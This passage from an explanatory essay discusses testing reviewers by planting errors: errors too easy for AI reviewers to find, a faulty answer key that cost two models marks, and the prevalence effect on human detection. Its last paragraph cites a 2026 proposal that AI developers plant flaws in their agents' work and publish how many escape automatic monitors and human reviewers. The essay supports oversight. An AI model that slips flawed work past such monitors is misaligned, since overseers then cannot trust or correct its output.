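Errors planted in documents can also be too easy to find. When Litvak first inserted 100 errors into psychology papers, AI reviewers found them so readily that the test was useless. Making realistic errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, such as removing the sentence that explained how researchers had calculated their main measure. A colleague who tests the treasurer only by swapping digits would not learn whether the treasurer notices missing entries.

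The answer key can also be wrong. Ahuja found that one of the study's "correct" answers was a mistake, so two models had lost marks for correct answers. And planting errors can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. People in the experiment by Epping and colleagues missed fewer cancerous cells when the test images contained more of them, so the treasurer's catch rate during a month of frequent planted errors will probably be higher than in an ordinary month.

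A test of the reviewer doesn't measure how often the AI system makes errors, so the treasurer needs both the reviewer's detection rate and the system's error rate. Large organisations lack detection rates for their reviewers too. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws in their own AI agents' work and publish the share that neither automatic monitors nor people catch. As of November 2026, no developer had published such a test of its human reviewers.
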